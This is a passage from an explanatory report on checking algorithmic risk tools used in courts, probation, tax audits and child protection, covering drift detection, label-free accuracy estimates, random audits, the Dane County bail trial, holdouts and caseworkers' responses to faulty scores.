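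Forcing a tool's answers to be consistent can hide its errors. Suppose the true risk of the man with the added conviction is 34% with two convictions and 40% with three. The tool's answer of 34% for two convictions was then right, and its answer of 28% for three was 12 points too low. If a developer replaces both answers with their average, 31%, the squared error falls, but both answers are now wrong and the contradiction that would have alerted an auditor is gone.

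Auditors can guard against this by keeping some rules secret from the developer. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to satisfy one rule, it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Among the forecasters they compared, those with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this link varied greatly by rule. The correlation between contradictions and error was as high as 0.92 for one rule about conditional probabilities. For the rule about an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on questions from prediction websites and −0.36 on questions from news articles.

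## Can falling accuracy be noticed before outcomes are known?

An agency can check a tool for consistency at any time, but a consistent tool can still lose accuracy when people or circumstances change. Outcomes eventually reveal the loss, often years later. Until then, the agency can monitor the completed forms and the scores for signs of change.

### The population stability index

Banks face the same wait, because borrowers may default long after the bank scored them. Many monitor their credit models with the population stability index, which compares the share of people in each score band now with the share when the model was built:

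index = sum over score bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. Suppose a court's scores have moved like this since it adopted its tool:

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
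| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual warning levels to a 1994 book by Lewis. A value below 0.10 calls for no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean the model needs rebuilding. By this standard, the court's value of 0.063 calls for no action, even though the share of defendants with high scores has risen by half. If the court detains everyone with a high score, it now jails 300 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 200.

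The levels are also the same however many people the agency has scored. Chance alone would produce a change as large as the court's about one time in six among 50 defendants, but almost never among 1,000. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people in ten equal bands, and the index exceeded 0.25 in 24% of them even though the population hadn't changed. They propose that an institution first decide how much change it can tolerate in any band, such as 5 percentage points, and then test whether the change is larger than that, with a limit that depends on the number of people. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also points out that the index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods.

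### Many variables and many alarms

An agency can calculate the index for each answer on the form as well as for the score, but separate checks can miss a change in how the answers combine. Suppose half of a court's defendants are under 25 and half have a pending charge, both last year and this year. Last year pending charges were equally common in both age groups. This year 80% of the younger defendants have a pending charge, compared with 20% of the older ones. The index is 0 for age and 0 for pending charges, but 0.42 for the four combinations of age group and pending charge.

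Thirteen yes-or-no questions can be answered in 8,192 combinations, too many to check one by one, so an analyst can train a model to tell old forms from new ones. If the model does no better than guessing on forms not used in training, there is no sign of a change. If it does better, the analyst can start by examining the answers it relies on most.

Repeated tests produce false alarms. If a court tests 13 answers every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it runs 156 tests a year and should expect about eight false alarms even if nothing changes. Staff who have investigated eight false alarms may not look closely at the next alarm.

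*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) describes control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s to detect changes with few false alarms. A typical chart triggers an alarm only when a figure is at least three standard deviations from its usual level. If 25% of a court's 500 monthly defendants normally have high scores, the upper limit is about 31%. With limits this wide, 156 checks a year produce a false alarm only every two or three years. However, wide limits also delay detection. If the true share rose to 28%, the monthly figure would exceed the limit in only about one month in twelve.

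### Has the tool become less accurate?

A change in what the forms record does not necessarily make predictions worse. Suppose the share of defendants recorded as having missed an earlier hearing falls from 30% to 15%. Defendants may have become more reliable, in which case the resulting lower scores may be right. Or the link to a neighbouring county's database may have broken, so that missed hearings there no longer appear and many scores are too low.

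Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, created two situations for a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one, customers really were less active. In the other, a simulated fault set the activity figures to zero for half of them. The researchers then estimated the model's performance by reweighting old cases, which is a common method. For example, if people under 25 have gone from 20% to 40% of a court's defendants, an analyst counts each old case of a person under 25 twice and every other old case 0.75 times, then recalculates the accuracy of the court's tool.

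Reweighting's estimate of performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by 0.01 when customers had really changed. When the data were faulty, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed (0.09). Another method, which assumes that the records have changed and the people haven't, was off by 0.05 when the data were faulty and by 0.41 when customers had really changed.

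An alarm can also be limited to harmful changes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on old outcomes to predict where the first one makes large errors, and trigger an alarm when such cases become more common. For example, if a court's tool has always predicted poorly for homeless defendants, a rise in their number would count as harmful. The second model only has to rank cases roughly, and the method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring, however often the agency checks. But this limit holds only if the cases that the second model wrongly flags don't become more common. If the court starts sending a van to bring homeless defendants to hearings and the tool's predictions for them improve, the second model will still flag them, and the limit no longer holds.

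### Average thresholded confidence

Some methods produce an accuracy figure directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a simple one called average thresholded confidence. A tool's confidence in a yes-or-no prediction is the probability it gives to the answer it chose, so a 30% risk of missing court means 70% confidence that the person will attend. The method has two steps:

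1. Take old cases with known outcomes and find the threshold t at which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the share of wrong predictions.
2. Count the new cases with confidence below t. Their share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a tool was right about 700 of 1,000 old cases. Because its confidence was also above 64% in 700 of the 1,000, the threshold is set at 64%. If its confidence is above 64% in only 620 of 1,000 new cases, its estimated accuracy is 62%. The method matches only the totals, so the 700 cases above the threshold need not be the 700 that the tool got right. It also assumes that the same threshold still works for the new cases.

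In 2022, Garg and colleagues found that this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On most of their image and text collections, the estimates were within about 6 percentage points of the true accuracy. But when the new images showed kinds of animals or objects that were missing from the training data, the better version of the method was off by roughly 7 to 18 points.

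Later tests on data more like a court's were less encouraging. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, used US census records to predict facts such as whether a person had a job, across 959 combinations of dataset and model. They measured errors in units of the chance variation expected among 2,000 people. Average thresholded confidence was off by 1.58 units for accuracy, hardly better than the 1.62 from assuming that nothing had changed. For the AUC it was off by 1.90 units, worse than the 1.45 from the same assumption. Their own method, which reweights old cases and recalibrates the tool's percentages before estimating its performance, was off by about 1 unit on both measures. Three of the four researchers work for a company that makes monitoring software, but they acknowledge that their method fails if the relation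 between characteristics and outcome changes.

The simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues are more worrying for risk tools, because they include logistic regression, the method behind the PSA. In one, the regression's accuracy fell by 3 points, and the estimate from average thresholded confidence was off by more than 6. In another, accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and every estimation method they tried was off by at least 26 points, so the estimates missed almost all of the drop. The relation between characteristics and outcome stayed the same throughout, but the mix of cases shifted towards those that a simple formula fits badly. For some more flexible models, the best estimates stayed within about 1 point of the true accuracy.

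Methods published in 2026 reduced the error in these estimates but did not eliminate it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gave each predicted category its own threshold, which reduced the average error of average thresholded confidence on image tasks from 4.4 to 3.5 points. But when the methods were used to estimate the share of each category's cases that a model finds, their average error was still about 15 points. That share matters more than accuracy when an outcome is rare. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a general-purpose image model as an outside reference. This second predictor helped only slightly, with an average error of 6.5 points compared with 6.7 for the best method without one.

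### Same forms, different outcomes

Better mathematics can't solve this problem completely. Suppose a tool uses a single fact, whether a defendant has missed a hearing before, and labels those who have "high risk". Last year 500 of 1,000 defendants had this label, and this year 600 of 1,000 do. At least three explanations fit:

| | High-risk people who miss court | Low-risk people who miss court | Total missed | Labels that are right |
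|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 250 | 65% |
| This year, if more people have missed a hearing before but the risk for each label is the same | 240 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 280 | 60% |
| This year, if missing court is more common but those who miss it, and those who attend, look the same as before | 400 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 500 | 70% |
| This year, if clerks have started counting excused absences, which moves 100 typical low-risk people into the high-risk group | 210 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 250 | 57% |

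This year's forms and scores are the same in the last three rows. A method that uses only this year's forms and scores and last year's outcomes must therefore give the same estimate for all three rows, although their true accuracies are 60%, 70% and 57%.

Garg and colleagues prove that analysts can't determine the new accuracy, even with unlimited data on the old cases and the new forms, unless they assume enough about the change to determine the new relation between characteristics and outcome. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a guarantee about accuracy requires a limit on how much this relation differs between the old and new populations, and that analysts generally can't estimate the difference without new outcomes.

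The court can still learn something from outside the data. If the clerks' instructions haven't changed and a sample of forms shows no excused absences, the explanation in the last row is unlikely. The court has to wait for people to attend or miss their hearings before it can choose between the other two.

### When no alarm sounds

In the example, the change at least shows up in the forms. It may not when a court starts sending reminders. If this year's defendants have the same ages, charges and records as last year's, the index is zero and every label-free estimate stays the same, even though the reminders have cut the true risk from 30% to 20%. The forms may change only later, when people come back to court with fewer missed hearings on their records. Leest and colleagues had a similar failure in one of their twelve simulated weeks of monitoring, when the share of customers who cancelled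 nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply, but their estimate missed the drop. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, which would be a short wait for a probation service.

A fault that is present from the first day also causes no drift. OxRec's software applied the wrong formulas from 2018, so comparing scores from 2019 and 2020 would not have revealed the fault, because both sets contained it. The repair in autumn 2025 probably changed the scores more than anything in the previous seven years, so it might have set off a drift alarm even though it improved the tool.

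A better baseline can reduce this blind spot. The probation organisations could have compared OxRec's first-year scores with those from the developers' earlier test on Dutch data, separately for prisoners and for other people. This might have revealed the effect of the swapped formulas within months. The effect could also have looked like a difference between the people in the earlier test and those scored in the first year, so someone would have had to check the software to find the cause.

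### What an alarm should trigger

After an alarm, an agency should check the software and data before refitting the tool, because weights refitted to faulty data will incorporate the fault. The easiest check is to run last year's forms through today's software. If any score differs from the original, the software has changed. Staff can then compare recent forms with the original court records, starting with the question whose answers have changed most. If a fault affects one form in ten, a random selection of 50 will almost certainly include at least one faulty form. The agency should also ask police, clerks and legislators' staff what changed around the date of the alarm.

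The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much it affects the predictions. In the subscription example, a failed link to customers' profiles affected many records in one week, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the system coded payment types mattered more. Leest and colleagues suggest that if performance seems to have fallen, an institution could switch to a fallback and warn those who use the predictions. A court, for example, could remove the percentages from its reports until it can explain the apparent fall.

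If the investigation doesn't explain the alarm, the agency needs outcomes and should collect the most informative ones first. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) includes this step in its monitoring method by obtaining the true answers for selected cases. A probation service must wait to learn whether people it has just scored are rearrested, but it can already check the records of people it scored a year ago.

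### What one-year rearrests can show

Suppose a tool gives the 500 people it scored most recently a 40% risk of rearrest within two years. In earlier groups, 60% of the people rearrested within two years were rearrested in the first year, so the agency using the tool should expect 24% of the 500, or 120 people, to be rearrested within one year. Instead, it finds that 150 were. Chance would produce an excess that large only about one time in a thousand.

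If the timing of rearrests is the same as before, the two-year rate should reach 50%, and the tool underestimates the risk. But if police have become faster at catching people, the two-year rate could still be 40%, with three-quarters of the rearrests in the first year. Interpreting even early outcomes therefore requires an assumption about what has changed, though a much weaker one than interpreting the forms and scores does.

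Early outcomes can show that a tool underestimates risk without any assumption about when rearrests happen. The two-year rate can't be lower than the one-year rate, so if 45% of the group have been rearrested after a year, the two-year prediction of 40% was too low, unless the difference is due to chance. But if only 10% have been rearrested after a year, the rate could still reach 40% by the end of the second. It therefore takes much longer to show that a tool overestimates risk, which is the error that keeps people in jail unnecessarily.

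A tool that makes a separate one-year prediction, as OxRec does, avoids the extrapolation. By about 2020, a year before the two-year figures were available, the probation organisations could therefore have compared predicted and actual one-year reoffending among prisoners.

The service also has to count everyone from the same starting point. If a court looks only at cases that have already closed, it will mostly see short, simple ones, and a defendant who has disappeared may keep a case open for years. Similarly, Leest and colleagues limited their use of recent loans because the only ones with known outcomes had ended early. Records also arrive late. If some arrests take three months to reach the database, this year's one-year rate will look too low beside an older group's complete figures. The service should instead compare it with the rate the database showed for the older group after the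 same length of time.

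## What do random samples and cases decided without the tool reveal?

Early outcomes provide evidence sooner, but some outcomes are never observed, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released or what an audit would have found in an unaudited tax return. Random selection can supply some of this missing evidence because it doesn't depend on the tool's score. If a tax office audits 1,000 randomly chosen returns, most will be ones that its tool ranked too low to audit.

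Agencies select cases at random for different purposes. In a random audit, investigators establish the facts of a random sample of cases, whatever the tool predicted. In a holdout, officials decide a random set of cases without the tool, so that the agency can compare the outcomes with those of cases decided with it. In a randomised trial of advice, officials see the score only in randomly chosen cases, to test whether seeing it improves their decisions.

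### How many cases are enough?

If a share p of all forms contain an error, the chance that n random forms contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 forms, that chance is about 5%. An agency that checks 300 random forms and finds no errors can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

If the agency does find errors, the margin around its estimate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

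If a random sample of 900 cases has an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 8% and 12%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The number of people the agency scores hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 900 is almost as precise for a national service as for a county.

Random samples often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one form in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300 forms. An agency that suspects a fault affects a particular group, such as prisoners serving short terms, can draw extra cases from that group and give them less weight when it estimates the overall fault rate.

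### Tax audits chosen by lottery

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most audits using rules, risk scores and staff judgement, but it also audits a random sample of taxpayers for research. Examiners check the sampled returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, along with 780,627 ordinary audits and about 148 million returns for 2014.

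The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates with two formulas, one that should understate it and another that should overstate it, and tested the method on North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was concentrated among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers.

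Ordinary records could establish the gap but not explain it. Black claimants might have underreported more tax, but the IRS knew the true amounts only for the people it had chosen to audit. The random audits supplied true amounts for a sample of all claimants. The researchers treated this sample as a miniature population and worked out whom the IRS would have audited under different selection rules, keeping the overall rate at 1.45% of claimants:

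| Claimants selected for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Those the IRS actually selected | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had looked for the most underreported tax, the gap would have reversed. The largest amounts came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and who were disproportionately not Black. The main IRS programme for auditing claimants instead looked for overclaimed credits, which often result from mistakes about which children a person may claim. A model can predict overclaimed credits well and still produce the gap. The last two rows suggest that prediction errors widened it further.

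Whether the IRS chose the wrong target is partly a policy question. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so the change would raise costs nearly tenfold unless the IRS audited fewer people. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the researchers simulated them with their own models, which produced a similar gap.

### Checking refused benefit claims

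American states must review random samples of unemployment benefit decisions, including refusals, to find problems that affect the whole system, as the workers' advocacy group NELP explains in *Workers Denied* (2025). Sampling refusals matters because when a person is wrongly refused and doesn't appeal, the records show no sign of an error.

Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states draw cases every week, and investigators reconstruct each decision from verified information. Each state samples at least 360 or 480 payments a year, depending on its size. It also samples 150 refusals based on past earnings, 150 based on why the job ended, and 150 based on other grounds.

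With a random sample of 150 cases, a state can measure a 10% error rate only to within about 5 points. But if a software fault caused 2% of the refusals of one type, a random sample of 150 of those refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. An investigator who finds one can then look for the cause.

Investigators apply the state's own law and written policies, so they wouldn't count a refusal as an error if it correctly followed a bad policy. In 2024, they reviewed 41% to 56% of refusals, depending on the type, without interviewing the claimant, who may be the only person who knows that a record is wrong.

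Courts can use this method to check facts that already exist. Clerks could redo 300 randomly chosen forms from the original court records and count the differences. But no investigator can establish what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate that, a court has to vary its decisions, or at least the advice that officials receive.

### The Dane County trial

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official and the lawyers received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a random half of hearings and neither in the other half, as Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

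The lottery used case numbers that a court employee assigned in sequence, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). In both halves, the official also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then missed court or was arrested, and cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe the second kind directly. But the lottery makes it possible to compare the two halves. Suppose each has 1,000 people:

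| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Apart from chance differences, both halves contain the same number of people who would avoid arrest on a signature bond. If officials who saw the score gave signature bonds to 10 fewer of these people, they must have imposed 10 more unnecessary cash bails. If they also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who were then arrested, the total number of errors would be the same in both halves. The researchers can calculate the difference in errors between the halves without knowing the number of unnecessary bails in either one.

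The calculation assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not be true if defendants hear about the score. PBS Wisconsin reported that, at a hearing in the county, the official ordered a signature bond and told the court that the decision would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### Officials with the score, without it, and the score alone

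Officials made the decision the PSA recommended in 70% of cases when they didn't see the recommendation and in about 76% when they did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the officials' error rate.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on the errors it would have made. In the half of cases decided without the score, officials gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond. The outcomes of the 195 are known. If police arrested a quarter of them again, or 49, the same rate as in the whole sample, following the PSA would have meant unnecessary cash bail for the other 146. Even if it had spared all 89 people unnecessary cash bail, the number of people given it unnecessarily would have risen by 57 in 943 cases.

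The researchers' full analysis also found that the PSA alone would lead to significantly more unnecessary cash bail. How much this matters depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits new violence. The evidence favoured officials if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a bond followed by a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a bond followed by new violence. No ratio between 0.01 and 100 gave a clear result in favour of the PSA.

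The recommendation depends on the county's grid as well as the scores, so a more lenient grid might have led to less unnecessary bail with the same scores. The trial's records can help test such alternatives. The researchers used them to evaluate Llama 3, a language model that was not used in the trial, and found that it also recommended too much cash bail. That model is long out of date, but an agency could test a newer one on the same cases.

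### What a result of "no effect" means

Griffin and colleagues reported on the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. The scores changed some decisions. Among people with an arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official didn't. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

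The claim in their summary that the tool "simply had no effect" is too strong. If 1,891 cases were 40% of the total, the trial had about 4,700 cases. A trial of that size would usually detect a 4-percentage-point difference in new criminal activity, but would miss a 2-point difference about two-thirds of the time.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave badly on a signature bond but not under, for example, a low cash bail. If that is right, much of the cash bail that Ben-Michael and colleagues count as correct prevented nothing, because they count it as correct whenever the person would have behaved badly on a signature bond.

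A trial of advice therefore can't by itself show that a tool is wrong. Outcomes may stay the same because officials ignore an accurate score, or because their decisions don't influence what people do. Officials who see a score in only half their cases may also respond to it differently from officials who always see it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how such differences can bias a trial's estimate.

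On 3 January 2020, four years before the researchers reported their results, the county was due to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. After that, it would have no new cases without the score.

### Keeping a holdout

The county could have preserved a comparison by continuing to hide the score in a holdout of, say, 5% of cases. The software should still calculate the hidden scores so that the agency can compare outcomes with predictions that nobody acted on. This can expose a performative prediction, which helps to cause the outcome it predicts. The earlier tool, for example, helped to cause the 76.7% rearrest rate it predicted. In a holdout, it would still predict 76.7%, but the actual rearrest rate would be 70%.

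A holdout removes the tool from the decision, but officials still detain some people, whose outcomes remain unknown. The officials may also have learned from past cases what the tool usually recommends.

The size of the holdout an agency needs depends on the difference it wants to detect. If a tool reduces missed court dates from 30% to 20%, an agency needs about 294 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or about 150 in the holdout if the other group is very large. To detect a fall from 30% to 28%, it needs about 4,000 in the holdout. A court that scores 10,000 people a year and holds out 5% would enrol 150 people in less than four months, but would take eight years to enrol 4,000.

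Learning this may harm people in the holdout. If the tool prevents missed hearings, 150 people without it will miss about 15 more hearings, and some of them may face arrest warrants. If the tool causes unnecessary detention, some people in the holdout will avoid being detained. The agency can limit the harm by deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be before it ends the holdout or withdraws the tool.

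The current pause in OxRec's use is a poor substitute for a holdout. It affected everyone at once, so anything else that changed in 2026 could also explain a difference in outcomes.

### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more direct test of whether predictions alter outcomes, called OP-AB. It has three steps:

1. For each case, toss a coin to assign a prediction of "yes" or "no", ignoring everything known about the person.
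2. Let the usual consequences of that prediction follow, and record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes of the two groups with a standard statistical test.

The coin toss is essential because a working tool gives "yes" to people who are already more likely to have the outcome, so their outcomes would differ from other people's even if the prediction had no influence. With random predictions, the groups are alike at the start, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is evidence that the predictions influenced them.

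The researchers also derive a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] ÷ [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

Here a₀ and a₁ are the shares of people who have the outcome after a "no" and after a "yes", and 3.841 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the shares are 20% and 30%, N is 144, which gives only about an even chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance requires the 294 people per group calculated above. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the cases available.

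Tests of OP-AB used simulated effects and records from an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random positions on its pages. In the shop's records, the position served as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a small effect on clicks in the men's data, which the method detected only 52% of the time with samples of 100,000. Nobody has shown how well the method works in a court.

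OP-AB can also miss an effect because it compares averages. Suppose a high-risk label leads to weekly appointments. The appointments might reduce missed hearings by 10 percentage points among forgetful people and increase them by 10 percentage points among people who lose their jobs because of the appointments. If the two groups are the same size, the average doesn't change, and the test detects no effect.

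A court could hardly give judges invented scores, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such interventions can be unethical. But the method suits harmless consequences. If a high score leads only to an extra text message, the court can send the message to a random half of defendants and learn whether it changes attendance.

### Should a lottery affect who goes free?

The objection to such experiments is that a person's liberty should depend on the facts of the case. A defendant usually can't choose how the court decides, whereas a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. If two defendants have the same record and one is released only because of a case number, the other has a reasonable complaint.

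In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, James Greiner, one of the Dane County researchers, argues that law should follow medicine and rely on randomised trials instead of anecdote and personal experience. Chance already affects liberty, since a defendant's release can depend on which judge is on duty. An experiment at least produces evidence that may help later defendants, though this doesn't compensate the person who was unlucky.

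Varying only the advice, as Dane County did, reduces the unfairness because an official still considers every case and can reject the recommendation. But the advice can still affect people's treatment. Among those with an arrest score of 5, showing the score reduced the share who received a signature bond by 13 percentage points. Varying the advice also provides no outcome data on people whom officials would detain with or without it.

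A court could instead randomise only close cases. If it normally detains everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it could use a lottery for people between 28% and 32%. The tool barely distinguishes between these people, so the lottery replaces a choice that was already nearly arbitrary. However, the court would learn only about people with predicted risks near the cut-off. If the tool gives a group a 60% risk and their true risk is 20%, the court will detain them all and won't discover the error.

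The most informative option is to release at random some people whom the court would otherwise detain, without detaining anyone because of the lottery. The court in the earlier example released 600 of 1,000 defendants and detained the other 400. Of those released, 20% missed court. Without further evidence, the failure rate with everyone released could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. If the court now releases a random 40 of the 400 and 12 of them miss court, the estimated risk is 30% among the 400 and 24% among all 1,000, with a margin of about 6 points for the latter. If the tool had predicted a 60% risk for the 400, this result would be strong evidence that the tool was wrong.

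The other 360 are no worse off than before, although they could fairly ask why they weren't chosen. The risk to other people is a greater problem, since a defendant released by lottery might injure someone who never agreed to the experiment. A court can exclude defendants charged with serious violence, but it then learns nothing about whether their scores are right.

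## Do staff, appeals and complaints catch the errors?

Few agencies will ever release people by lottery to test a tool. Most rely on officials who see a score alongside the rest of the file, and on people who object when a decision goes against them, to notice the tool's mistakes. Both groups have information that the tool lacks, but they also dispute correct scores.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

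In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

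A software fault then created a natural experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, including for families' past contact with the child welfare system, so workers saw some wrong scores, though most were only slightly wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 referrals where they had a free choice.

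| Cases | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases marked mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly marked mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | about 30% |

Workers were best at recognising families whose scores were too low. When a case should have been marked mandatory, they investigated it about as often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later visits supported their judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

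Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. Below the top scores, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. They investigated 57% of the families that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with about 45% of all referrals, so the wrong label probably led to some unnecessary investigations.

The workers did take some account of the tool. Before August 2016 they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They could combine the score with the call itself and the county's records, which still showed the correct history. Dutch probation officers using OxRec, however, could not tell from the files they read that the software was applying the wrong formula.

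The study may overstate the workers' skill. The researchers recalculated the scores later, after some records had changed, for example because the agency had identified a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, workers would appear to have spotted underestimates in some cases. The researchers expected such changes to matter less than the fault.

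The workers saw only the final score, and although they corrected many individual decisions, they apparently didn't discover the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the screen had also displayed the data used to calculate the score. A worker who saw "0 earlier reports" for a family with a long file could have reported the error immediately. But the researchers warn that workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

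These workers had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of colleagues who had worked without the tool. An agency with high staff turnover can't assume its staff will keep the ability seen in Allegheny, although the study doesn't show that newer workers miss more errors.

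### How caseworkers explain a surprising score

Decisions alone don't show what officials think when a score surprises them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams discussed each case and reached a view before looking at the score.

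When the score matched their view, staff moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score. Staff disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped staff interpret a 12, but nobody discussed the percentages.

When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually found a reason to discount it. They said the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it couldn't know about a recent divorce. Some of these objections were correct, since the tool didn't use the current report. But some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the tool didn't use criminal records.

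Such explanations can hide a fault. One team saw a score of 1, lower than they had expected, and reasoned that the family probably had no history. A database error that erased a family's history would produce the same low score, and the same explanation would seem to fit.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned not to investigate but reconsidered after a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Across the referrals, scores were not significantly associated with decisions, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out up to about 80% higher odds of an investigation for a score 10 points higher. The county had only recently introduced the tool, and the teams knew researchers were recording them.

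If staff decide mostly on other grounds, they will disagree with accurate scores as well as faulty ones. Their expectations can still help test the tool. One caseworker said the tool had a problem if the score wasn't high after a child in the family had died. An agency could turn that remark into a consistency check and run it on every file.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. An official may act on a false warning, or overlook a problem because the tool gave no warning. Research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complicated tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to account for one's decisions reduces it. In one study they summarise, Maryland judges received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to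 discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

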